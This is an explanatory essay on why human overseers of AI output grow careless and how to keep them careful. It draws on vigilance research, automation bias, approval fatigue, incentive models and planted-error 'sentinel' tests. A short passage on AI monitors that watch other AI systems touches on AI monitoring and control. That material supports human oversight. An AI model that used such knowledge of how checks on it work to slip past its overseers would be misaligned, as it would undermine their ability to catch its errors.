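# Keeping human oversight careful: removing penalties, delegating the monitoring and testing the overseers

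## Why people who watch for rare errors stop looking

Human oversight means having people watch a process and step in when it goes wrong. An overseer's job is to detect and stop errors made by a machine or by other people. Overseers include airport screeners who read X-ray images of luggage, laboratory staff who re-read samples, insurance staff who review claims, and software developers who approve the steps of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little human direction. For AI systems, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed. They judge its success by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

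An overseer's miss rate is the share of real errors they let through, and their false alarm rate is the share of sound items they wrongly stop. Neither rate alone is a good measure of how well the overseer does, because an airport screener who stopped every bag would miss nothing but would also stop every harmless bag.

Errors are rare in many of these jobs. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks. An overseer in such a job spends nearly the whole day confirming that nothing is wrong, and tends to look less carefully over time. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly as a limit on human attention, while economists ask how much of a burden careful looking is for the person who does it.

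### Attention as a cost

The economic side starts with *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), by the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Economic theory in the 1950s assumed that people know all their alternatives, can work out what follows from each, and can rank the results on a single scale. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when a choice is at all complex, and he wanted a theory that fitted the information and computing capacity they actually have. He called this idea bounded rationality, which means choosing sensibly with limited time, attention and information instead of finding the best possible choice.

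Simon replaced the search for the best choice with a stopping rule. A person selling a house settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, without calculating what another month of waiting might bring. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon called this satisficing, and added that the standard changes with experience, rising when good options are plentiful and falling when they are scarce. An overseer faces a similar choice with every item. Looking longer would always yield a little more information, but it takes effort, so at some point the overseer has to decide that they have examined the bag or file enough.

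In a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length, Simon observed that information uses up its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." He added that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost. Similarly, in oversight, a machine can add ten pages to a case file at almost no cost to its owner, but the overseer has to spend time reading them.

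Organisations then influence where that time goes. Simon's lecture describes two departments he studied in Milwaukee in the 1930s, which ran the city's playgrounds together and agreed on their purpose but quarrelled constantly over money. Neither could measure how much a dollar spent on maintenance or supervision contributed to that purpose, so each judged spending by its own idea of what a playground was. Simon argued that when people cannot connect a goal to particular actions, they fall back on lesser goals that they can connect. In oversight work, speed could easily become such a goal, because a manager can count finished items every hour but may never learn how many errors got through. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, list incentives and control systems among the mechanisms that guide attention inside a firm.

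A competing incentive is a reward or penalty, such as a speed quota, that makes careful checking costly to the overseer. Economists treat the situation as one between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it and whose effort the principal cannot fully see. (The "agent" here is a person or firm, and has nothing to do with AI agents.)

### Mackworth's clock

Psychological research on this problem began with a military one. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts how British airborne radar observers, hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay, missed more and more signals as their watches went on, even though they had extensive training and good reason to care. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

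In Mackworth's task, as Shalev describes it in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low, but a break at that point restored it completely. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while the National Academies chapter reports a more modest loss of about 10 percent in accuracy after half an hour, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours.

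This decline in detection over a period of watching is called the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments have reproduced it, though how fast and how far detection falls depends heavily on the task.

Two of Mackworth's variations are relevant to what an employer might do about it. In one, participants also waited for instructions by telephone, and after an hour they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for the call worsened their overall performance, but detection rose sharply once the message arrived. In the other, participants were told to be on high alert and expect more signals once a second display showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, but this had no effect.

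The telephone call in Mackworth's experiment may have helped because of what the caller said or because it broke the monotony, and the experiment's design cannot separate the two. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, groups the call with the half-hour break, as an interruption. The result therefore does not establish that encouragement works and warnings do not.

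### Rare targets and reliable machines

Apart from the effects of time on watch, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites the original finding by Wolfe and colleagues that the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when targets went from half of all images to one in a hundred. According to the explanation it describes, people searching for something rare give up on each image sooner and also become less willing to report a target. The effect extends beyond student volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

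Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking because a machine produced it. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which covers both omission errors, where a person fails to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift.

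Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem decades earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In chemical plants and similar industries, Bainbridge wrote, engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators, including watching the automatic system for failures. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and operators will not closely watch a system that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

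The operator's other remaining task is to take over in an emergency, but skill at running the plant fades with disuse. One of her ironies is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to software that asks its user for permission as it works. They describe approval fatigue, in which users gradually start approving requests without reading them after many routine ones. Their proposals rest on decades of automation research, newer studies and users' reports. They did not run their own experiment on AI overseers.

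### A claims reviewer

At a health insurer, an AI system might read each claim, draft a decision to pay or refuse it, and send the draft to a reviewer for approval. She approves several hundred a day. Nearly all the drafts are correct, and her employer rates her on speed.

In an invented but plausible case, she handles 400 files in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, four of the day's drafts contain errors, scattered among 396 sound ones. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes, because she must compare the draft with the policy and the medical notes. Checking all 400 files that way would take more than 33 hours. If she did it anyway, she would close 96 files a day while her colleagues closed 400, and her rating would reflect the 304 files she hadn't closed but none of the errors she had caught.

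So she skims. There are two quite different reasons why she might, and they call for different remedies.

She may be unable to stay attentive. By mid-afternoon she has read hundreds of near-identical files, and she looks at a wrong date without noticing it. She is already trying to catch errors, so a bonus for accuracy would not change much. The radar observers are the clearest example, since they had about as strong a motive to stay alert as anyone could have.

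Or she may be able to read the file carefully but have no good reason to. She expects to find nothing, careful reading would lower her rating, and nobody tells her when she misses an error. Skimming is then a sensible choice under bounded rationality, and telling her to be more careful does not change those incentives. Economists have worked out formally when checking is not worth the effort.

Laboratory research supports distinguishing between observers who stop looking and those who look but fail to detect or report a target, although experiments cannot always separate the two. Since the 1960s, researchers have divided a fall in detection into a loss of sensitivity, meaning that the observer has become worse at telling targets from non-targets, and a stricter criterion, meaning that the observer wants more evidence before reporting a target. In 1963 the psychologists Jerison and Pickett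 pointed to another factor, the observer's decision whether to look at the display at all. *The vigilance decrement* notes that someone who stops looking for a while makes fewer correct reports and raises fewer false alarms, a pattern that is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lost sensitivity. The review concludes that no single explanation will account for the fall in detection.

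The stricter criterion may be quite reasonable. On one account in that review, people begin a watch expecting too many targets, and report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. By then they expect looking to find little, so they lack a reason to look, even though nobody has penalised them for it. An employer could therefore abolish every speed requirement and still have reviewers who expect their next file to be fine.

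Kunar and colleagues offer some evidence that motivation affects performance even when targets are rare. Untrained volunteers searching mammograms missed fewer cancers after the experimenters stressed the medical importance of the task. In another experiment, the experimenters falsely told volunteers that they were missing far more cancers than average. These volunteers missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue did not measurably change. They had become more willing to say "cancer", which is useful in a screening clinic only up to a point.

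### Three supports

An organisation or regulator can remove penalties, delegate the monitoring or test the reviewers. Each measure addresses one of the two causes better than the other.

Removing competing incentives means taking away the rewards and penalties that discourage checking. For the claims reviewer, the insurer would drop the speed rating, or at least stop penalizing her for slow but well-founded refusals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this for people who oversee AI agents, and also recommend rewarding good oversight directly. The measure helps when reviewers lack a reason to check. It does little for a reviewer who is too tired to see the wrong date, though a slower pace may give her time for a break.

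Delegated monitoring gives one specialist, body or machine the job of watching for many people who would otherwise each have to do it. It mainly addresses inability. Simon counted dividing decisions among specialists as one of the standard ways organisations cope with limited minds, and Bainbridge's automatic alarm is a version of delegated monitoring. The newest version is an AI monitor, an AI system that reads the activity of other AI systems and flags what looks wrong. According to Simon's 1971 essay, any such arrangement saves attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A monitor that sent the claims reviewer eight doubtful files a day would leave her time to read them, but one that attached a page of warnings to all 400 would give her more to read than before. Somebody also has to check the monitor, as Bainbridge pointed out about the alarm, and that person will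 be watching something that fails even more rarely.

A planted test is a known error that someone secretly puts into the normal flow of work to see whether the overseer catches it. Depending on the field, people also call it a sentinel, a canary, a seeded flaw or a gold item. Calibration testing is the regular use of planted tests to measure an overseer's detection rate and correct it through feedback, rest or training. It is the only support meant to address both causes. The reviewer gains a reason to read because her misses can now be detected, and her employer can see when her detection rate is falling and give her a break or a different task. Planting enough errors should also weaken the prevalence effect by making errors less rare.

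The objections to testing overseers with planted errors are old and fairly serious. Mitchell and colleagues point out that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers can use the data for other purposes, such as performance ratings. Tests meant to restore attention would then give overseers one more competing incentive. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert was a mistake, because they would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which computer assistance made results worse because the operators still made every decision themselves, and checking the computer only added to their work. A claims reviewer who mistook planted errors for the AI system's own could end up in the same position. Telling her after each test which error was planted would probably help, since she could then judge the AI system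 on its own record.

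## Economic models of when careful checking does not pay

In economists' models of skimming, someone like the claims reviewer can accept a machine's output or spend effort examining it. Her employer rewards or penalises the result, and she picks whichever option leaves her better off on average. The models leave out tiredness and habit, so they are poor descriptions of any particular reviewer, but they are useful for estimating how much careless checking would remain if people had no such weaknesses.

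### The threshold for accepting a machine's answer

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, analyse a person who receives a recommendation from an AI system and can accept it or work the case out herself. P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right, and P_H is the probability that hers would be. She earns a reward γ if the final answer is correct and loses a penalty β if it is wrong. Working the case out costs her effort λ, measured in money, whether or not she gets it right.

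If she accepts, her expected payoff is

P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β = P_AI·(γ + β) − β

If she works the case out, it is

P_H·(γ + β) − β − λ

The β standing alone appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing what remains by (γ + β) shows that she accepts whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Someone who cared only about accuracy would accept whenever the AI was at least as accurate as she was. The last term lowers that threshold, and lowers it further when effort is large compared with what she personally stands to gain or lose.

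Suppose she would be right 95% of the time and the AI 90% of the time. She earns 6p for a correct answer, as in the baseline version of Holstein and colleagues' experiment, and loses nothing for a wrong one. Effort costs her 1p, an invented figure. The threshold is 0.95 − 0.01/0.06, or about 0.78. The AI's accuracy is well above that, so she accepts its answer even though her own would be more likely to be right. Accepting earns her 5.4p on average, while working the case out earns 5.7p minus 1p for effort, or 4.7p.

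Holstein and colleagues argue that overreliance can come from the incentives alone, because she knows both accuracy rates and reasons correctly. Better explanations of the AI's reasoning would help her only if they let her work out the case faster or more accurately. Otherwise the employer would have to raise γ + β above 20p, more than three times its current level. The gap disappears only when effort costs nothing. Holstein and colleagues are most worried about medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where large caseloads keep effort costly.

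The stakes in this formula are the reviewer's own. Wrongly refusing a claim may cost a patient thousands, but that affects the reviewer's choice only to the extent that her employer passes the loss on to her or she cares about it herself. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference by giving the worker and the institution separate values for success and failure. In its main example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The worker decides how much of the job to hand to the AI and how hard to verify its output. In this model, access to AI can never leave the worker worse off, because she can ignore it, but it can leave the institution worse off.

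Their model also predicts sudden changes. For any given level of verification, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work she delegates, so her best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore switch her from doing the job by hand to passing on the AI's output unchecked, and two workers who differ slightly in their ability to spot its errors can make these opposite choices. An employer may see no gradual decline in care before a worker switches.

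### Adding a penalty for checking

Holstein and colleagues' model has no penalty for careful review as such. The extension that follows is not theirs, but it takes only one more symbol. Let κ be what the employer takes from the reviewer, in pay or in her rating, each time she works a case out and so finishes it slowly. She pays κ in exactly the cases where she pays λ, so the two add together:

P_AI ≥ P_H − (λ + κ)/(γ + β)

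With κ at 2p and everything else as before, the threshold falls to 0.95 − 0.03/0.06 = 0.45, so she would accept answers from an AI that was wrong more often than right.

The penalty and the effort deter the reviewer in the same way, but the employer can abolish the penalty κ with a memo and can reduce λ only by making the work easier. Abolishing κ brings the threshold back to 0.78. An AI that is right 90% of the time is still above it, so in this example removing the penalty isn't enough to make her check. It does lower the stake needed to get her to work the case out from 60p to 20p, which makes other remedies much cheaper.

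A penalty may also fall only on reviews that contradict the machine, for instance if a manager asks for a written justification of every override. Suppose each case is a yes-or-no question and the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would then disagree with it in 14% of cases, so a 2p penalty for disagreeing would cost her about 0.3p per review on average, which does little to discourage checking. The penalty has more effect once she has checked and disagrees with the AI. She is right in about 68% of those cases, so overriding the AI raises her expected reward by 2.1p before the penalty. If the penalty were 3p, she would not report errors she thought she had found, and an insurer that judged the AI by counting her overrides would overestimate its accuracy.

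Holstein and colleagues' own proposal is a bonus θ for working a case out and getting it right. This changes the condition to

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The effort term disappears when θ = λ/P_H, which is just over 1p in the example. If the 2p speed penalty stayed in place, the bonus would have to be about 3.2p, and two-thirds of it would go to offsetting the employer's own penalty.

Setting the right bonus is harder in practice. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that effort and human accuracy are difficult to observe and vary from person to person, and that ordinary salaried jobs leave little room for payments per case. The employer also has to know whether the reviewer actually worked the case out, and some participants in the experiment collected a flat bonus by only appearing to do so.

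### Speed and care as rivals

Part of λ is mental effort, and part is time the reviewer could have spent on other files. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard account of what happens when two duties compete for a worker's effort and time and the employer can measure only one. Economists writing about AI at work still cite it, for instance in *When Less Is More* (2026), which discusses incentives for adopting AI.

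In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker divides her effort between duties, and working harder at one makes the other more tiring. If the duties are speed and care, and the employer pays for speed but cannot measure care, the worker will still do some careful work unpaid, until a little more would become a burden. Each extra unit of speed makes her reach that point sooner, displacing C₁₂/C₂₂ units of care, where C₁₂ is how much a unit of speed adds to the burden of being slightly more careful and C₂₂ is how much a unit of care adds to it.

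The employer's best rate of pay for speed therefore depends on

B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

where B₁ is the value of a unit of speed to the employer and B₂ the value of a unit of care. (The full formula also scales this down to allow for the worker's dislike of uncertain pay.) When the displaced care is worth as much as the extra speed, the best payment for speed is zero. In that case a plain salary beats a bonus scheme, even though the employer can measure speed perfectly well. The argument relies on the worker doing some careful work without being paid for it, so it has more room for conscientiousness than most models of this kind.

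If the claims reviewer checks a file for five minutes instead of skimming it for 72 seconds, she loses the time to skim about 3.2 more files. If the insurer paid her 50 cents for each file she closed, a full check would cost her $1.58 in lost pay. With one draft in a hundred wrong, she would give up about $158 for every error she found. Paying her more per file would not help, because doubling the rate would double the loss too. In the threshold, λ would rise in proportion to γ, so their ratio would not change.

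### What happens as the machine improves

The discussion so far has treated the AI's accuracy as fixed. In a 2025 working paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what happens as it rises, and called the result the human-AI contracting paradox. As the AI fails less often, careful reading finds fewer errors, so the employer has to pay the reviewer more to read carefully. Cachon said in a webinar, summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, that the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better."

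Knowledge at Wharton's partly AI-written summary of the research lists three things a rational firm might do even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results: hold back on advanced AI, let the AI run alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The economist Susan Athey had earlier reached a conclusion similar to the third option. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* describes a scenario in her model that works best when the AI makes bad decisions often enough to keep its human co-workers "on their toes." Bainbridge's warning about lost trust is hard to weigh against this because reviewers in the payment models respond to the AI's error rate, and the models do not represent trust separately.

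Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version of Bastani and Cachon's result, which they treat as a special case. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e) that rises at an increasing rate. If the AI has made an error, she catches and corrects it with probability q(e), which rises at a decreasing rate and reaches 1 at full effort. Her final output is wrong only when the AI errs and she misses the error, so it is correct with probability 1 − p·(1 − q(e)). The employer can see whether the output was correct but not her effort.

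Suppose the employer pays a reward R for each correct item. The reviewer chooses e to maximise

R·(1 − p + p·q(e)) − c(e)

Her best choice is the effort e at which a little more effort adds as much expected reward as cost, so R·p·q′(e) = c′(e). R is multiplied by p because her effort makes no difference on items the AI got right.

If q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, this condition becomes e = R·p. To keep her effort at 0.5, where she catches half of the AI's errors, the employer must set R = 0.5/p.

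| AI error rate | Reward per correct item | Average pay per item | Average pay if she made no effort | Errors caught per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 | 0.5 |

In every row, effort adds 0.25 to her average pay and costs her 0.125. She could collect the rest of her pay by submitting the AI's answers untouched. The employer pays 95 for each error caught in the top row and nearly a million in the bottom row, because each tenfold improvement in the AI makes the reward ten times larger and the errors ten times rarer. If a single error could bring down an aircraft, catching it might be worth even the price in the bottom row, but an insurer would presumably stop paying for checks well before the price rose that high.

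Yin and colleagues prove that this pattern does not depend on the simple forms. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct items, and the reviewer values money in proportion to its amount, then keeping her effort above any fixed level requires average pay of at least C/p, where the constant C depends on that level. Auditing a random sample of items and paying only for those does not lower this minimum.

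They then allow any payment rule that depends on which items turned out correct, including bonuses for high overall accuracy and payments for agreeing with other reviewers. Average pay for the same kind of reviewer must still be at least C·log(1/p). This follows from the condition on effort above, because the reviewer's pay has to rise more and more steeply as accuracy approaches 100% to keep effort worthwhile, and adding up those slopes gives the logarithm. This minimum also grows without limit, but it only triples as the error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001, while the minimum for straight-line rules grows a hundredfold.

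The general theorem covers only a fixed payment rule and a fixed number of items, where the same rule must sustain effort at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate could judge larger batches instead. With p at 0.001, a prize of about 824 for a batch of 1,000 items, paid only if every item is correct, would also hold effort at 0.5. The average cost would be about 0.50 per item instead of 499.75. This calculation is not in Yin and colleagues' paper. The larger batch works because it contains one AI error on average, so the reviewer again has something to find.

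However, few employers could run such a scheme. They would need to know the right answer to all 1,000 items, and a reviewer who did exactly what they wanted would still lose the prize about 39% of the time. A reviewer who realised early that she had let an error through would have no reason to read the rest.

Both theorems also assume that pay cannot fall below zero. If the employer could fine the reviewer 500 for each error she missed, she would choose the same effort, and her fines would average only 0.25 per item, which a modest base wage would cover. But no ordinary employee could accept a fine 4,000 times larger than the cost of her effort on one item, especially when she would still miss half the AI's errors at the agreed level of effort. Heavy fines for misses would also encourage her to stop anything doubtful. The model leaves out this effect because its reviewer never raises a false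 alarm.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors at a rate the employer chooses, so that the reward for effort no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

In models with different set-ups, better AI can also produce worse results. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, show that more AI assistance can lower productivity when workers choose their own effort and the AI is sometimes unreliable. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites work by Lu and Tomlin in which managers given a forecasting machine may put less effort into their own forecasts.

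### Redesigning the job around low effort

An employer facing these costs might stop asking for careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) study when that becomes the profitable choice. A worker in their model chooses between high effort, which costs her c_H and always produces a good result, and low effort, which costs her c_L and produces a good result with probability q. (This q is a fixed number, unlike Yin and colleagues' q(e).) The firm sees only the result and cannot pay a negative wage, so the harshest penalty it can impose for a bad result is to pay nothing.

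If a good result earns a wage w, high effort is worth her while when w − c_H ≥ q·w − c_L, or

w ≥ (c_H − c_L)/(1 − q)

Here 1 − q is the chance that low effort shows up as a bad result. When careless work usually turns out fine, that chance is small and the wage has to be large, the same difficulty Yin and colleagues describe. But Fahn and colleagues hold q fixed and look at the costs of effort. They assume that AI makes both kinds of work easier but helps more with merely acceptable work, citing studies in which AI tools sped up early drafting and helped weaker performers most. This widens the gap between c_H and c_L, which raises the wage needed for careful work.

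They call a job "good" if it pays for high effort. A good job gives the worker discretion and responsibility for quality, and may pay more than she needs to stay. A "bad" job pays a flat wage for low effort, just high enough to keep her.

An example with invented figures shows how both the firm and the worker can lose. A good result is worth 20 to the firm, and low effort produces one 90% of the time. High effort costs the worker 2 and low effort costs her 1, and she could get 7.8 elsewhere. A good job requires a wage of 10 and leaves the firm a profit of 10. A bad job would pay 8.8 and leave an average profit of 9.2, so the firm offers the good job. AI then cuts the cost of high effort to 1.8 and of low effort to 0.5. The good job now requires a wage of 13 and leaves a profit of 7, so the firm switches to a bad job, which pays 8.3 and leaves an average profit of 9.7.

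The firm loses 0.3, and the worker loses 0.2 because her pay net of effort falls from 8 to 7.8. If the firm could see her effort and pay for it directly, the AI would make high effort cheaper and leave more for them to share. Fahn and colleagues prove that both can lose in this way for a range of outside offers. When the worker's outside offers are worse than those in this range, the switch raises the firm's profit at her expense.

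A firm in the lose-lose range would prefer not to have the AI, but it may not have that choice. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought official subscriptions to AI language models, while employees at over 90% of the firms surveyed used personal AI tools at work. Workers who quietly adopt AI make their jobs easier at the current wage, and the firm then redesigns the jobs.

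This result is rather discouraging for oversight. If vigilance became more expensive, an insurer could keep a person in the process but reduce the reviewer's job to approving drafts on a screen at a flat wage, with no expectation that she will find much. Fahn and colleagues suggest policies that improve workers' alternatives, such as unemployment benefits, because firms gain less from bad jobs when they must pay workers well anyway. Their mechanism is theoretical, and the studies they cite support its assumption about effort more than its prediction about how firms redesign jobs.

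### How well the assumptions hold

Yin and colleagues' model assumes that the reviewer knows exactly how often the AI errs. A real reviewer has to guess, and her effort depends on her guess. If the employer sets a reward of 50 to suit an error rate of 1%, but she believes the rate is 0.1%, her effort drops from 0.5 to 0.05. If she believes it is 2%, she makes the maximum effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* models how workers' mistaken beliefs about AI's ability affect where they put their effort, and whether a better AI improves the joint result. Huang and colleagues report that their main results still hold when people have such mistaken beliefs.

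Some evidence points the other way from the models, with people relying too little on AI. Wharton Human AI Research describes a study by Alex Moehring of Purdue University and collaborators in which hundreds of professional radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. Holstein's reviewer would not have made that mistake, because he knows both accuracy rates and accepts the AI's answer whenever that is worthwhile. The models probably fit someone approving hundreds of routine drafts better than a specialist reading a scan.

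Error rates also vary by type of case, which can help the employer. Suppose the AI is wrong on one file in ten within a difficult tenth of the caseload, and on one in a thousand elsewhere. A reviewer who couldn't tell the two groups apart would face an overall error rate of about 1.1%, and under Yin and colleagues' simple forms she would need a reward of about 46 per correct file to keep her effort at 0.5. If she could tell them apart, a reward of 5 would be enough on the difficult files, which contain 92% of the errors. For this reason, Knowledge at Wharton advises preferring AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Cachon describes knowing when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing the AI's output.

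Most of these models also leave out professional pride. Knowledge at Wharton asserts, without giving data, that professional norms cannot sustain attention on their own when AI rarely fails. That may depend on what the reviewer takes pride in. If she values catching errors, her satisfaction acts like a larger reward R and is multiplied by the same small p, so it shrinks as the AI improves. If she likes reading a file properly whether or not she finds anything, she will make some minimum effort however accurate the AI is. Gans, in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, starts from workers of the second kind, who choose to spend unpaid time on tasks they enjoy. Fahn and colleagues also allow for a little of this, by treating intrinsic motivation as one possible reason why a worker without incentives still makes a low level of effort.

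Checking a machine's drafts may not be that kind of task. Holstein and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that working with AI often improves performance but can reduce people's intrinsic motivation. But stressing the importance of the task did help Kunar's volunteers. An employer would be taking a risk if it relied on reviewers' pride alone, but it would probably overspend if it assumed they had none.

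The assumption that effort is a free choice fits worst with the psychological research. In Yin and colleagues' model, full effort catches every error, and a large enough reward will always produce more effort. But strong motivation did not protect the radar observers. If a tired reviewer can catch at most 40% of errors, no payment will get her to 50%. Holstein and colleagues cite related research by Ho and colleagues showing that performance pay improves quality only on tasks where more effort leads to better work.

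Tiredness can change whether the reviewer should defer to the AI. In the opening example, deferring to the AI was worse for the patient because she would have been right 95% of the time and the AI only 90%. If a long afternoon reduced her accuracy to 88%, accepting the AI's answer would be better for everyone, and a bonus for working cases out herself would make the results worse. She would need a break to restore her accuracy before an incentive to check could help.

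## Economic models of planted tests and hired monitors

An employer whose AI system rarely errs has to pay a lot for careful checking, because reviewers seldom find anything. Economic theory offers two ways to reduce that cost. The employer can plant errors for the reviewer to find, or people who need the same process watched can share the cost of one monitor. But a hired monitor may also stop looking, so somebody has to check the monitor.

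### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a scheme in which the employer independently turns each task into a planted test, which they call a sentinel, with probability ρ. The employer knows the right answer to a sentinel and makes the AI system show a wrong one. On all other tasks the AI works normally. The reviewer knows ρ but cannot see which tasks are tests. She earns a bonus b for each planted error she corrects, on top of her base pay.

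She has to choose how hard to look before she knows what kind of task she has. As before, effort e catches an error with probability q(e) and costs her c(e). If μ(b) is the value she places on the bonus, her expected gain from each task is

ρ·μ(b)·q(e) − c(e)

She raises her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brought in:

ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e)

The AI's own error rate does not appear in this condition, so her effort stays the same however good the AI becomes. The employer sets ρ and b, and can therefore choose how much effort to pay for.

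With the simple forms q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the condition becomes e = ρ·μ(b). Suppose the reviewer is indifferent to risk, so that μ(b) = b, and the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks and pays a bonus of 10. Her effort is then 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She catches half of the planted errors, and half of the AI's own errors too, because she cannot tell them apart. Her average bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task. For an AI that errs once in a thousand tasks, rewarding correct output instead of planting errors would cost the employer nearly 500 per task for the same effort.

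Many employers already check a random sample of finished work, but this has a much weaker effect than planted tests, because effort on an ordinary item raises the overseer's pay only when the AI got it wrong. If the employer checks 5% of ordinary items and pays 10 for each correct one, the overseer's effort is 0.05 × 10 × p, where p is the AI's error rate.

| AI error rate | Effort with spot checks | Average pay from spot checks | Effort with planted tests | Average pay from planted tests |
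|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

At an error rate of 1%, spot checks cost twice as much as planted tests and produce a hundredth of the effort.

Planted tests limit the bonuses needed to motivate effort, but they cannot make real errors more common. Out of 1,000 tasks, 950 are ordinary. If the AI errs on 1% of those, the reviewer catches about 4.75 real errors and the bonuses total 250, or about 53 per real error caught. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bonuses per real error caught rise to about 526, compared with nearly a million under a plain reward for correct output.

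The employer can also run fewer tests and pay a larger bonus. Testing 1% of tasks with a bonus of 50 produces the same effort at the same average cost, provided the reviewer does not mind risk. Most people do mind it, which makes frequent tests with modest bonuses cheaper for the employer. Suppose a bonus is worth only its square root to the reviewer. To keep her effort at 0.5 when testing 5% of tasks, the employer would need a bonus of 100, at an average cost of 2.5 per task. When testing 1%, the bonus would have to be 2,500, at an average cost of 12.5.

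Frequent tests take up working time, however. Yin and colleagues' main application is data labelling, where people correct an AI's labels for use in statistics, and a planted test produces no new label. For a fixed bonus, and if tests cost almost nothing to make, they find that the best rate is

ρ = (−w₀ + √(w₀·(w₀ + b·μ(b)))) / (b·μ(b))

where w₀ is the base pay per task. With base pay of 0.25, a bonus of 10 and a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the best rate is about 4.8%.

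So far the evidence for the scheme comes only from simulated workers. Yin and colleagues tested it on real survey and protein data, with workers programmed to choose their effort as the model predicts. The scheme reduced the budget needed to reach a given precision by about 80% on the survey data and 70% on the protein data. In another simulation, workers put in only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort, and the scheme still did better than the alternatives. These results help estimate how much an employer would save if people behaved roughly as the model predicts, but they cannot establish that people behave that way.

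The model also leaves out false alarms. Its reviewer has to supply the right answer, so she cannot earn a bonus by objecting to everything. But a claims reviewer who only approves or refuses could earn every bonus by refusing every claim, so her employer would have to penalise wrong refusals as well.

### Making planted errors look real

Yin and colleagues suggest combining two ways to make the tests. The employer can alter the AI's output, for instance by changing a date or an amount in a draft decision. This is easy to do in large numbers, but the altered drafts may not resemble the AI's real mistakes. The employer can also reuse real mistakes that reviewers corrected in the past, which look natural but are limited in supply. An employer who does not control the AI can instead add cases that the AI is known to get wrong, although this changes the mix of work.

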